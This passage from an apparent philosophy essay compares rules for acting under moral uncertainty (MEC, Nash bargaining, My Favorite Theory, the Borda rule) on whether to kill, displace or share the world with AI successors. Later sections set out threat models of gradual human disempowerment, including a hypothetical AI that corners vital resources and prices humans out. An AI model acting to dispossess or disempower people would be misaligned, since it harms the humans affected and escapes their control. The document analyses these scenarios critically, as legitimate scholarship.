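Their first example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One moral theory tells her to pay for deworming pills for distant children, and another tells her to support local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, and note that some large philanthropists appear to do something similar. MEC rarely recommends this. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 40% in one on which it does five times as much when spent on soup. If she gives *d* percent of her money to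 deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*,

which is highest when deworming gets everything.

In their model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The *disagreement point*, which is what happens without a contract, is the proportional split. No representative has to accept a contract that is worse for their theory than the split, so Jane departs from the split only when doing so is better for some theories and worse for none.

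In another case, Jane has half her credence in total utilitarianism, which supports funding fertility treatment, and half in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which supports funding contraception. If she splits the money between the two programs, their effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria do some good according to both theories, so their representatives agree to a contract that puts all the money into bed nets.

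Land, energy and raw materials are also divisible. If we apply the model to the worked case with a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory, its representative gives 40% of all resources to successors, and the special-obligation theory's representative gives 30% to humans. The rights theory permits both the Share option and the Humans only option, so its representative could give the remaining 30% to either group or both. Successors would get between 40% and 70% of the world, compared with almost 90% under Share. They might get more through trade. For instance, if the special-obligation theory gives weight mainly to the Earth and the impartial theory values distant star systems just as much, both representatives gain when humans keep the planet and successors take the stars.

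This model assumes the proportional split and does not prove it. It gives little reason to accept that a 1% credence in a theory entitles that theory to 1% of the planet, beyond the appeal of cases like Jane's.

### A bargain between two theories

Whether to kill everyone is a choice between separate options rather than a division of resources, so we need a way to bargain over such options. The usual method comes from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together the parties' gains over the disagreement point for each option, and selects the option with the highest product. An option that gives two parties gains of 4 each has a product of 16, so it beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6, which has a product of 12.

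Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. First, rescaling a party's scores doesn't change the winner. Second, no other option is better than the winner for at least one party and worse for none. Third, parties in identical positions do equally well. Fourth, removing a losing option doesn't change the winner, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already applied Nash's rule to moral theories. Their version weights the theories by credence, which we can do by raising each theory's gain to the power of our credence in it. If we leave the rights theory aside, the impartial theory has credence *p* and the special-obligation theory has 1 − *p*. We assume that without an agreement, each theory gets its worst outcome, which scores 10 for the impartial theory (from Humans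 only) and 0 for the special-obligation theory (from Kill).

| Option | Impartial gain | Special-obligation gain | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Displace | 88 | 10 | 88^*p* × 10^(1 − *p*) |
| Share | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Humans only | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Share wins until *p* reaches about 0.96, and Displace wins above that. An option can't win if any theory with nonzero credence ranks it worst, because its gain under that theory is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Kill therefore can't win while the special-obligation theory has any credence.

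Even a theory with hardly any credence gets this veto, so the veto protects humanity less well than it appears to. Suppose the decision-maker gives one-in-a-million credence to a view on which Share is the worst outcome, perhaps because humans would live in comfort but be obsolete in a world run by their superiors. That view vetoes Share, the impartial theory vetoes Humans only, and the special-obligation theory vetoes Kill. Only Displace is left, so humans lose everything they own because of a theory the decision-maker considers almost certainly false.

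Adding a worse option to the list also removes the veto. With Torment available, the two theories' worst outcomes are −1,000 and −100, so every other option gives both theories a positive gain. When *p* is below about 0.58, the winner is then Humans only, and when *p* is above about 0.98, the winner is Kill.

Allowing the parties to agree on a lottery weakens the veto too. When *p* is above 8/9, a gamble between Share and Kill has a higher product than any single option. When *p* is 0.95, that gamble would give a 55% chance of killing everyone. Each theory can then keep its worst outcome from being certain, but can't rule it out.

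### What happens if they don't agree

Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the veto by using a different disagreement point. When options are separate, each representative holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in the representative's theory, and the winner chooses. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win.

They illustrate this with a flooded mine that has ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. You can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or six giraffes and twelve canaries. You give equal credence to a theory on which every animal has equal value and one on which a canary is worth a quarter of a giraffe. The options score 10, 20 and 18 on the first theory, and 10, 5 and 9 on the second.

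 Drawing lots would give them expected scores of 15 and 7.5, so both representatives agree to save some of each.

In the worked case with *p* at 0.5, the tickets give Kill and Humans only an even chance each if there is no contract. The expected score is then 55 for the impartial theory and 50 for the special-obligation theory. Share raises these scores to 90 and 80, so both theories accept it.

At a *p* of 0.1, the special-obligation theory's expected score from the lottery is 90, so its representative won't agree to Share. But the lottery has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and a deal can be better for both sides. The impartial representative can promise to choose Share if it wins. In return, the special-obligation representative can promise that, if it wins, it will choose Share with a one-in-fifty chance and Humans only otherwise. This deal raises both expected scores and removes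 the risk of extermination.

When contracts can include any such lottery, Nash's rule often picks a gamble. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' simplest version, the decision-maker actually draws lots. If you have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and no contract is possible, you push him with 10% probability. They admit that this is divisive, as one of them finds it plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In their second version, the decision-maker takes the option that the bargain makes most likely. The table uses this second version for the lottery, and adds two other things that could happen without an agreement.

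| If the theories don't agree | Humans only wins | Share wins | Displace wins | Kill wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst outcome | never | below 0.96 | above 0.96 | never |
| They draw lots by credence | below 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.90 | never | above 0.90 |
| Nobody builds successors | always | never | never | never |
| Successors take over by force | never | never | never | always |

In the last two rows, the default is already the outcome that one theory ranks highest. No bargain could improve on it by that theory's ranking, so the default stands whatever the credences are. Both defaults are realistic, because humanity has no successors until somebody builds them, and afterward the successors might not need anyone's agreement. The lottery at least ties the default to credence, but the result still depends heavily on the choice of default, much as it depended on the penalty on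 killing under MEC.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim that bargaining resists fanaticism. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the winner unchanged, so a theory can't dominate a decision just by assigning higher stakes. This is right for finite scores, and an impartial theory therefore gets no advantage from astronomical ones. But if the rights theory gives Kill a score of minus infinity, any chance of Kill in the lottery makes that theory's disagreement point minus infinity too, and Nash's rule has no finite gains to multiply.

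Another problem is that the result can depend on whether the theories bargain over decisions together or separately. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. Half her credence is in a utilitarian theory that slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. The other half is in a common-sense theory that strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors the homeless. If she bargains over both decisions together, each theory gives way on the decision that matters less to it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If she takes the decisions separately, each is a tie, so she might kill the one and fund the homeless, which both theories rank below the result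 of the joint bargain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any choice between these approaches is arbitrary, except bargaining over a plan for one's whole life. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now, which in Jenny's case means a plan covering both choices. This gives a government a reason to decide together whether to create AI successors and how to protect humans afterward. But it would also have to be able to bind later governments, and the AIs, to protecting humans.

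### Asking what the decision-maker would want

Normalization and bargaining both prevent swamping by ignoring the size of a theory's numbers. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that MEC goes wrong earlier, by using the value that a theory assigns to an option. Makins would instead use the strength of the decision-maker's own desire for that option, on the supposition that the theory is true. The rest of the calculation stays the same, with each desire multiplied by the credence in the theory.

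In Makins's example, a lottery winner can give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. An impartial theory with a credence of 0.4 scores the charity at 1,000 and the relatives at 10, and a family-centered theory with a credence of 0.6 scores them at 40 and 60. MEC favors the charity by 424 to 40. But someone who imagines that the impartial theory is true might still care about their family and have only a somewhat stronger desire to help the charity, since the theory doesn't require the strength of their desires to match its scores.

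Makins argues that this also solves two other problems. A theory that only forbids acts, like the Ten Commandments, assigns no numerical values to acts, but a person can suppose that it is true and ask how much they would then want to obey it. And because all the desires belong to one person, the theories don't need a common scale. Richard Bradley has objected that we can't meaningfully compare desires held under different suppositions. Makins replies that we compare beliefs this way without trouble, as when we ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

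An official might want Share more than Kill even supposing that the impartial theory is true, because they could not bear to have their own neighbors killed. If they would also want Share more on the other two suppositions, no credence in the impartial theory could make Kill the rational choice for them. This result does not depend on a veto or on an estimate of how bad a rights violation is.

The same freedom means the proposal doesn't protect anyone from an official with different desires. Someone who would want to kill humanity even if the rights theory were true makes no mistake by this standard, and Kill can be rational for them at any credence. Makins accepts this because the proposal concerns only whether people choose effective means to what they want, so we can still condemn what they want on moral grounds. Swamping can also return for anyone whose desires are that extreme, such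 as a committed successionist who would want Kill a million times more than Share if the impartial theory were true.

That is a reasonable limit for a theory of individual rationality, but replacement would affect everyone. A government contains many people with different desires, and it would have to combine their desires before it could use Makins's method. To do that, it would have to compare how strong different people's desires are. Economists have the same problem with welfare, and normalization was meant to solve it for theories.

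## Following one theory instead of hedging

Suppose a government exterminated humanity because its calculation favored Kill. If the rights theory is true, the government would have done something monstrous, and its confidence in the impartial theory would hardly seem to matter. *Externalists* hold more generally that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident they are in each. On their view, moral uncertainty can't change what someone should do, although uncertainty about facts can, as it does for the doctor with three drugs. Externalists therefore see no point in looking for the best way to combine theories.

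Other philosophers agree that people's moral credences matter, but think people should act on the theory they find most credible and ignore the rest. This view, called My Favorite Theory, also rejects compromise, but it can require a committed impartialist to choose Kill even if the rights theory is true.

### Externalism

Brian Weatherson's main argument for externalism is about motives. Good people care about their friends, keeping promises and not hurting anyone. Someone who spares a life only because killing *might be wrong* seems to care about rightness in the abstract, which Weatherson considers a kind of fetish.

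Weatherson also argues by analogy with self-interest. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he gives some credence to the view that seeing beauty is good for people even if they don't enjoy it. In the example, that view is false. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. If doubts about what is good for us don't affect what we should do for our own sake, moral doubts shouldn't affect what we morally should do.

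MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob has better uses for his time than visiting a gallery he doesn't enjoy. But if two routes home were equally long and easy, and only one passed beautiful buildings, it would make sense for him to take that one. They also see no reason why a good person can't be motivated by both concern for other people and a desire to act rightly.

Andrew Sepielli argues that moral uncertainty would matter even if caring about rightness as such were a fetish. People can care about both kindness and honesty, for example, and be unsure which matters more. Weatherson himself allows that someone may avoid an act because it might be cowardly. Similarly, an official could reject Kill out of concern for people who may have a claim not to be killed, without thinking about wrongness.

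Elizabeth Harman argues that people are to blame for wrong acts they believe are required, because anyone with such a belief doesn't care enough about the features that make the act wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was sure he was right. But they think someone who examines all the available evidence and arguments and still gets the answer wrong has done everything we can expect. This is plausible for small mistakes, but harder to accept for a successionist who kills everyone after conscientiously studying moral philosophy for twenty years.

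Brian Hedden argues that maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) across moral theories faces serious problems, partly because the theories lack a common scale. He concludes that there is no interesting sense in which what we ought to do depends on our uncertainty about basic moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him in noting that it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory could cover such uncertainty.

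But some cases don't need a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally. If she orders the foie gras, she risks doing wrong and gains nothing, which seems like a mistake even if animal welfare turns out not to matter.

They also return to Susan, who in this version has one vial of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee and doesn't know how much chimpanzees matter. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will conclude after long reflection. She should surely buy it. Yet on each moral view she considers, the best option is to give the medicine to the patient that view favors and keep the $5. An externalist who says only that she should do what is best can't explain why she should buy the letter.

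Krister Bykvist, one of MacAskill's coauthors, argued in earlier papers that a conscientious person may knowingly do something slightly wrong to avoid risking something much worse. The book adds that we can judge people in two ways, since a choice can fit a person's moral beliefs and still be wrong, just as someone deceived by an evil demon may reason well from the evidence and still have false beliefs. Externalists could then keep their account of which acts are wrong while accepting that people also need guidance when they don't know which acts those are.

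Abelard Podgorski identifies a problem that arises when beliefs about facts depend on beliefs about morality. Suppose a government has asked a panel of wise advisers whether the welfare of AI successors matters as much as human welfare, and must act before it can read the answer. Its credence that the panel said "yes" will depend partly on its credence that "yes" is correct. The government therefore can't easily follow an externalist's advice to use its factual credences and ignore its moral ones. Podgorski argues that existing views on both sides handle such cases badly, but that only those who think moral uncertainty matters can adopt his solution.

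Externalism gives the verdict most people would want about someone who wrongly believes replacement is required. If the rights theory is true, that person ought not to kill or dispossess anyone, however sure they are. MEC, by contrast, makes Kill appropriate for anyone certain of the impartial theory.

However, externalism protects humanity only if the true theory does. If the impartial theory is true, someone with 99% credence in an absolute ban on killing still ought to exterminate humanity, and Harman's argument suggests that they might be to blame for refusing. A government that doesn't know which theory is true also can't use externalism to decide what to do. Under externalism, a successionist's confidence doesn't make killing right, but we would still have to rely on our own moral beliefs to decide whether to stop them.

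### My Favorite Theory

The philosopher Edward Gracely proposed in 1996 that people who are uncertain about ethics should work out which theory is most likely to be right and do what it requires. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already do something like this. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians, and try to live accordingly.

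Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this view in 2014. One attraction is that it never requires comparing the stakes of different theories. Another is that it avoids *value pumps*, series of choices that leave a person with something worse than they could have kept.

My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, is open to value pumps. Under this rule, the manager with three job applicants would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone could charge the manager a small fee for each swap until they were back to the applicant they started with. A person who always follows one theory can't be exploited this way unless the theory's own preferences are cyclic.

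The simplest version of My Favorite Theory has trouble with ties. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view at any time, he is permitted to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version forbids him to switch to the view he violated most recently. When the favorite theory ranks the options equally, their version also uses less credible theories to choose between them, so Jane should order the risotto.

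In the worked case, the other two theories split the remaining credence equally, so the impartial theory has the most credence whenever *p* is above one third. When *p* is 0.34, My Favorite Theory recommends Kill even though the other 66% of credence belongs to theories that rank Kill last. When *p* is below one third, the special-obligation and rights theories tie for the most credence. Both permit Humans only, and the special-obligation theory requires it, so Gustafsson and Torpman's version recommends Humans only.

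My Favorite Option does somewhat better. It gives the same results as approval voting in which each theory approves only its best options. Kill therefore wins only when *p* is above one half, but Share never wins.

| Credence in the impartial theory | My Favorite Theory | My Favorite Option | MEC with no penalty for violating rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Humans only | Humans only | Share |
| 0.34 | Kill | Humans only | Share |
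| 0.6 | Kill | Kill | Share |
| 0.9 | Kill | Kill | Kill |

At a credence of 0.34, My Favorite Theory faces a problem even if we don't compare stakes, because the decision-maker thinks Kill is probably the worst of the four options. A defender can reply that preferring Share here assumes a common scale, which the theories may not have. That is a fair answer to the complaint that My Favorite Theory ignores the stakes, but it doesn't resolve this problem.

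### How many theories are there?

The result also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose a decision-maker with a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory realizes that it comes in two versions, one that measures well-being by happiness and one that measures it by satisfied desires. If they give each version 0.2, the special-obligation and rights theories, with 0.3 each, become the favorites. The choice changes from Kill to Humans only, even though the decision-maker's total credence in impartialism is still 0.4.

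Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as versions of one theory only if you are certain that you will never face a choice in which they differ about what you should do. This rule isn't arbitrary, but it splits people's credence among many theories. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Tracy, who is 98% confident that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view. Her remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, which is therefore her favorite theory, and she must do what it requires even when that is wrong according to all 98 versions of the other view.

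The same thing could happen with rights. Suppose someone has 90% credence that killing is wrong unless it saves enough lives, and divides this equally among a hundred possible thresholds, all of which forbid Kill. Each version then has a credence of 0.9%. If the other 10% is in a single version of the impartial theory, following My Favorite Theory means choosing Kill. In practice the impartial theory would also divide into many versions, so whether humanity survived could depend on which theory had more unsettled details.

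Gustafsson replies that if the complaint about Tracy's case is that she follows a theory that is probably wrong, it relies on something like My Favorite Option, which is open to value pumps. If the complaint is that the 98 versions belong together, there must be a better way of counting theories, and My Favorite Theory can use it. He adds that a bias against theories with arbitrary details may be justified, since arbitrariness counts against a theory. But Tracy should already have taken that into account when she gave the whole family a credence of 98%, so penalizing it again for having many versions would count the same fault twice.

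Tarsney proposed a coarser version of the view, which groups theories that share a scale. The decision-maker applies MEC within the most credible group and ignores the others. If the impartial and special-obligation theories share a scale, their group is always more credible here than the rights theory. The winners are then the same as under the staged approach, which is a great improvement. But the rights theory now has no influence. With credences of 0.5 in the impartial theory, 0.05 in the special-obligation theory and 0.45 in the rights theory, Kill scores 50 and Share scores 49, so the decision-maker must kill everyone despite a 45% credence that doing so violates a constraint.

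### Changing one's mind

Gustafsson later found a problem that he considers decisive against My Favorite Theory. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories that both tell you to bring about the best outcome. You know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but you don't know which one. Reading it will raise your credence in that theory to ½ + *ε*, where *ε* is less than ¼. You will then choose between going up and going down.

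| | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports the first theory: up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports the first theory: down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports the second theory: up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports the second theory: down | 4 | 4 |

My Favorite Theory tells you to go up in both cases, since the theory you have come to favor prefers 5 to 4. Now consider this plan before you read the paper. If the first theory is true, the chance that the paper supports it is ½ + *ε*, so the plan's expected value on that theory is

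(½ + *ε*) × 5 + (½ − *ε*) × 1 = 3 + 4*ε*.

If *ε* is 0.1, this is 3.4, while going down in both cases is worth 4. The second theory gives the same figures, so both theories rank the plan you will follow below one you could have followed instead. The argument doesn't require comparing values between theories, because you calculate each expectation separately, assuming that one theory is true.

My Favorite Option, the Borda rule, and range and variance normalization all fail in the same way. With only two options, none of them can do anything except follow the more credible theory. (It may seem odd that the stakes depend on what the paper concludes. Gustafsson gives a longer case in which a separate random event determines the stakes, and the favored plan is worth 5 + 3*ε* on each theory when another plan is worth 6.)

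The four options in the worked case produce a similar result. Suppose a government has no credence in the rights theory and equal credence in the other two, and expects a new argument to raise its credence in one of them to 60%. Under My Favorite Theory, it will choose the Kill option if the argument supports the impartial theory and the Humans only option if the argument supports the special-obligation theory.

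| Plan | Expected score on the impartial theory | Expected score on the special-obligation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever theory the argument supports | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 |
| Share in either case | 90 | 80 |

Both theories strongly favor committing to Share. When these are the only two theories, the Borda rule always chooses Kill or Humans only, so it makes the same mistake as My Favorite Theory. Variance normalization chooses Share in both cases, which avoids the mistake here, but it fails in Gustafsson's example.

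The government could make a plan before hearing the argument and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that the government would then be ignoring new moral evidence, and that it is hard to see why plans made at one particular time should have special authority later. Applying the Borda rule or normalization to all the plans available at the start would also help, but only by letting options that are no longer available affect the choice.

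MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between theories stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson therefore concludes that MEC may be the best approach available, but he leaves open that it may be irrational to give credence to more than one moral theory. If so, there would be no need to compare theories, but a government that is uncertain would still have to work out which one to accept.

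### Constraints and whole plans

Gustafsson's argument assumes that both theories judge a plan by its expected value. But a constraint against killing can forbid killing now without requiring people to minimize the killing they do over their lives. Most people who accept such a constraint would deny that you may murder one person today to stop yourself from murdering two tomorrow. They can therefore say that a plan's expected value doesn't determine whether each act in it is permissible.

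Even so, a rights theory can imply that one plan is better than another. Suppose the government instead has equal credence in the impartial and rights theories. If the rights theory is true, following whichever theory the new argument supports carries a 40% chance of exterminating humanity, while committing to Share carries none. Anyone who believes in rights should prefer committing to Share, whether or not their theory quantifies how wrong extermination is.

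However, when the argument supports the rights theory, Share and Humans only are both permissible. If the impartial theory breaks that tie in favor of Share, following the argument has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96 on that theory, which is better than 90. Neither plan is then better on both theories, so Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply.

His case against sticking to a plan is also weaker if rights matter. He argues that options no longer available shouldn't affect what to do now, but acknowledges in a footnote that this principle may look less plausible to people who reject consequentialism. Suppose the government promised to protect humans, and they agreed to let it build successors because of that promise. On a rights theory, the earlier decision still has authority because of the promise. A later government that favored the impartial theory would need some other reason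 to keep the promise, such as a law it couldn't easily repeal.

### Uncertainty about the decision rule

Someone who is unsure about morality will probably also be unsure whether to use MEC, the Borda rule or My Favorite Theory. Choosing between them seems to require a further rule, which they could also be unsure about, and so on without end. Weatherson uses this regress to argue that we should not use any rule for handling moral uncertainty, and should simply do what the true morality requires.

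MacAskill and colleagues respond that even if people can be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that anyone is uncertain at all of them at once. Human minds are limited, and most people lose track by the third or fourth level. MacAskill and colleagues sketch a theory on which you follow the first rule in the series that you're certain about. This theory applies whether or not you believe it, but they think every theory must include some requirement like that, since someone could doubt even the requirement to "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit".

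Tarsney agrees that at least one norm must apply to people regardless of what they believe, but denies that it has to be a first-order moral theory such as utilitarianism. It could be a norm about how to act under moral uncertainty. The regress argument would then support externalism only about decision rules, and people's credences in moral theories could still affect what they should do.

Philip Trammell has proved that a definite answer is sometimes possible even with uncertainty at every level. Suppose a government has equal credence in the impartial and special-obligation theories, so Kill scores either 100 or 0. It is also evenly split between two rules for combining these scores. One rule takes the expected score, which is 50. The other, more cautious rule averages the expected score with the lowest possible score, giving 25.

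The government can treat 50 and 25 as the two possible scores and apply both rules again, which gives 37.5 and 31.25. A third round gives about 34.4 and 32.8. With more rounds, both scores approach 33.3. The same process gives Share a score of 83.3, so the government can rank Share first without ever being certain which rule is right.

Trammell's theorem requires a finite number of rules, each of which gives every option a score and responds smoothly to small changes in the scores it starts from. The decision-maker must have the same credences in the rules at every level. Whenever the possible scores differ, the final score must also lie strictly between the highest and lowest of them, so that each round narrows the range. (A second theorem drops the conditions about smoothness and equal credences by continuing the series past all the finite levels.)

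Some well-known rules don't narrow the range. Maximin takes the lowest score, and even a small credence in it at every level can determine the result. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of scoring 1 and a 1% chance of scoring 0. Someone with 99% credence in maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) and 1% in maximin at every level would value it at 0, below an option certain to score 0.0001. Adding some credence in the opposite rule, which takes the highest score, prevents any answer because the range never shrinks.

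The theorem also assumes that all the scores are on one scale. We therefore can't use it to choose between MEC and the Borda rule, because Borda scores depend only on rankings. Nor can it include a rights theory that forbids Kill without specifying how bad Kill is.

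## Does the prohibition cover displacement, extinction without killing, and AI decision-makers?

The worked case uses a rights theory that forbids dispossession as well as killing. Many people who are certain that killing is wrong would hesitate to protect property with the same absolute ban, since governments tax people and sometimes force them to sell their land. Almost every decision rule gives a different result if the ban covers less.

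### A ban on killing alone

Suppose the rights theory forbids only Kill and ranks the other three options equally. Each of those three now has one option below it and none above, so its Borda score on this theory is +1. Kill still scores −3, and the scores on the other two theories don't change. The totals are:

- Kill: 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3
- Displace: *p*, because −1 on the special-obligation theory and +1 on the rights theory cancel out
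- Share: −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*
- Humans only: −3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 5*p*

| Credence in the impartial theory | Kill | Displace | Share | Humans only | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Humans only |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Displace |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Displace |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.5 | Kill |

When *p* is below one third, the winning option is Humans only. Displace wins from there to 0.6, and Kill wins above that. Share never wins outright and ties for first only when *p* is exactly one third, alongside Displace and Humans only.

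Under the wider ban, Share won when credence in the impartial theory was between one third and about 0.53. A decision-maker with a credence of 0.4 would therefore have let humans keep a protected share of the world, but under the narrower ban takes everything they own. Oddly, the narrower ban also makes extermination a little harder to justify, because Kill now has to beat Displace, which is a stronger alternative than Share was.

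Other rules also become more favorable to Displace. The table gives the credences in the impartial theory at which it wins.

| Decision rule | Ban on killing and dispossession | Ban on killing only |
|---|---|---|
| MEC with an infinite penalty for whatever the ban covers | never | above 0.81 |
| Borda rule | never | 1/3 to 0.6 |
| Head-to-head votes (the uncovered set) | never | 1/3 to 0.5 |
| Variance normalization | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.96 |

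Even someone whose favorite theory is the rights theory can end up choosing Displace. Suppose their credence is 0.45 in the rights theory, 0.3 in the impartial theory and 0.25 in the special-obligation theory. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of My Favorite Theory lets less credible theories break ties. Under the wider ban, the impartial theory breaks the tie between Share and Humans only in favor of Share. Under the narrower one, Displace is part of the tie, and the impartial theory prefers it. (Approval voting with a generous line is an exception, because Share wins either way.)

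### Which objection applies

AI could take humanity's place in several ways, and the objections to them differ.

| How humanity gives way | Does a right against killing apply? | Do property or political rights apply? | Does a special obligation to humanity apply? | Does consent remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | yes | yes | yes | only for those who consent |
| Dispossession | only if people die of it | yes | yes | yes, as far as property goes |
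| Gradual loss of power | no | political rights might | yes | doubtful |
| Childlessness | no | no | disputed | yes, if it is genuine |
| Successors as a backup | no | no | it may favor them | there is little to object to |

Perhaps a person can waive their own right not to be killed, but they can't waive anyone else's. If 99.9% of humanity agreed to die, Kill would still involve murdering the eight million people who hadn't agreed. A referendum would not waive their rights, since the right belongs to each person separately.

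It is less clear who could waive a special obligation to humanity, because it is less clear to whom humans owe it. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out that philosophers who write about extinction use the word "humanity" in many senses. If it means the people now alive, they could release one another by unanimous consent. If it also includes past and future generations, the living can't speak for everyone they owe it to. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used "human" more broadly, to include descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. In that sense, humanity could outlive the last member of *Homo sapiens*, and an obligation to humanity might provide no objection to Displace.

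Taking the only food a person has is a way of killing them, so even the narrower ban would forbid some kinds of displacement. In the worked case nobody dies from being displaced, and the objection rests on property rights. But if humans willingly sold everything they had, one sale at a time, a believer in the wider ban would have no complaint about dispossession. They would then rank Displace level with Share and Humans only, and with that ranking Displace wins from one third to 0.6.

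### Losing power without losing any rights

Something like this might happen without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, with no coordinated attempt to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

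If machines did all the work better and more cheaply, that dependence would end. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. The economic power of AI-run firms would also help them influence laws and public opinion, which would make the trend harder to reverse.

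Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. Under *relative* disempowerment, humans stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Under *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. The second would look much like Displace, even if every transaction along the way were legal. (*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.)

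Some opponents of replacement argue from self-protection that people may keep their part of the world and raise their children in it without first proving that the universe is better for having them. This principle is appealing, but AI developers and the AIs themselves could claim the same permission to pursue their own aims. Adding a ban on aggression doesn't solve the problem, because developers could sell powerful systems to willing customers, and those systems could then buy up the world without attacking anyone.

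*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) gives an extreme version in which an AI acquires, by permissible means, a large part of the resources civilization needs and refuses to sell them to humans at prices they can afford. People then have fewer children because they can't afford to raise them. Many libertarians would limit property rights when a monopolist owns all of something vital. But D'Alessandro doubts that any clear principle would rule out the catastrophes and still preserve robust self-ownership rights.

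A rights theorist could appeal to political rights instead. If people have a right to govern themselves, they might lose it while they still have money and homes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, and counts them as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining it. This helps show what consent could cover. People often delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and governments, but keep the power to change the rules or dismiss whoever is in charge. That is very different from agreeing to an arrangement that nobody can undo, which would also bind children who never had a say.

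The harder question is who would be violating the right. Suppose a million companies each transfer a millionth of humanity's economic power to machines. No company dispossesses anybody, and each is only switching to a cheaper supplier, as companies have always been free to do. A constraint applies to each agent's own acts, and none of these acts breaks it. Similarly, under Tarsney's treatment of risk, a thousand separate choices could be permissible even when a single choice with the same effects was not.

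One could say that the companies violate the right together, or that the government violates it by letting this happen. But many deontologists think that failing to prevent a harm is less seriously wrong than causing it, and some of those companies might have closed if they had held back. A special obligation applies much more directly. If all humans owe something to humanity, each has a reason to protect it from any threat, including one that nobody in particular has caused. Displace scores only 10 on the special-obligation theory, however it comes about. Most of the protection against harms of this kind therefore has to come from that theory, which has no veto.

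### Having no children

Humanity could also end because people stopped having children. Nobody would have to die early, and nobody would have a claim that others should reproduce. David Benatar thinks it would be better if humans died out, but he accepts extinction only through childlessness, not through killing.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four objections to extinction: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilization would be lost, existing people would suffer or die, and they would experience psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two matter to a contractualist, who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. If people chose to have no children and lived out their lives in comfort, a contractualist would have no obvious complaint.

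Trauma is still a concern. The last people would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, and might lose interest in projects that depend on there being a future. Benatar accepts that having a few more children could be justified to make the end less miserable. Extinction also wouldn't require everyone's agreement, because the population eventually dies out if the birth rate stays low enough. A minority who wanted descendants could have children without preventing extinction.

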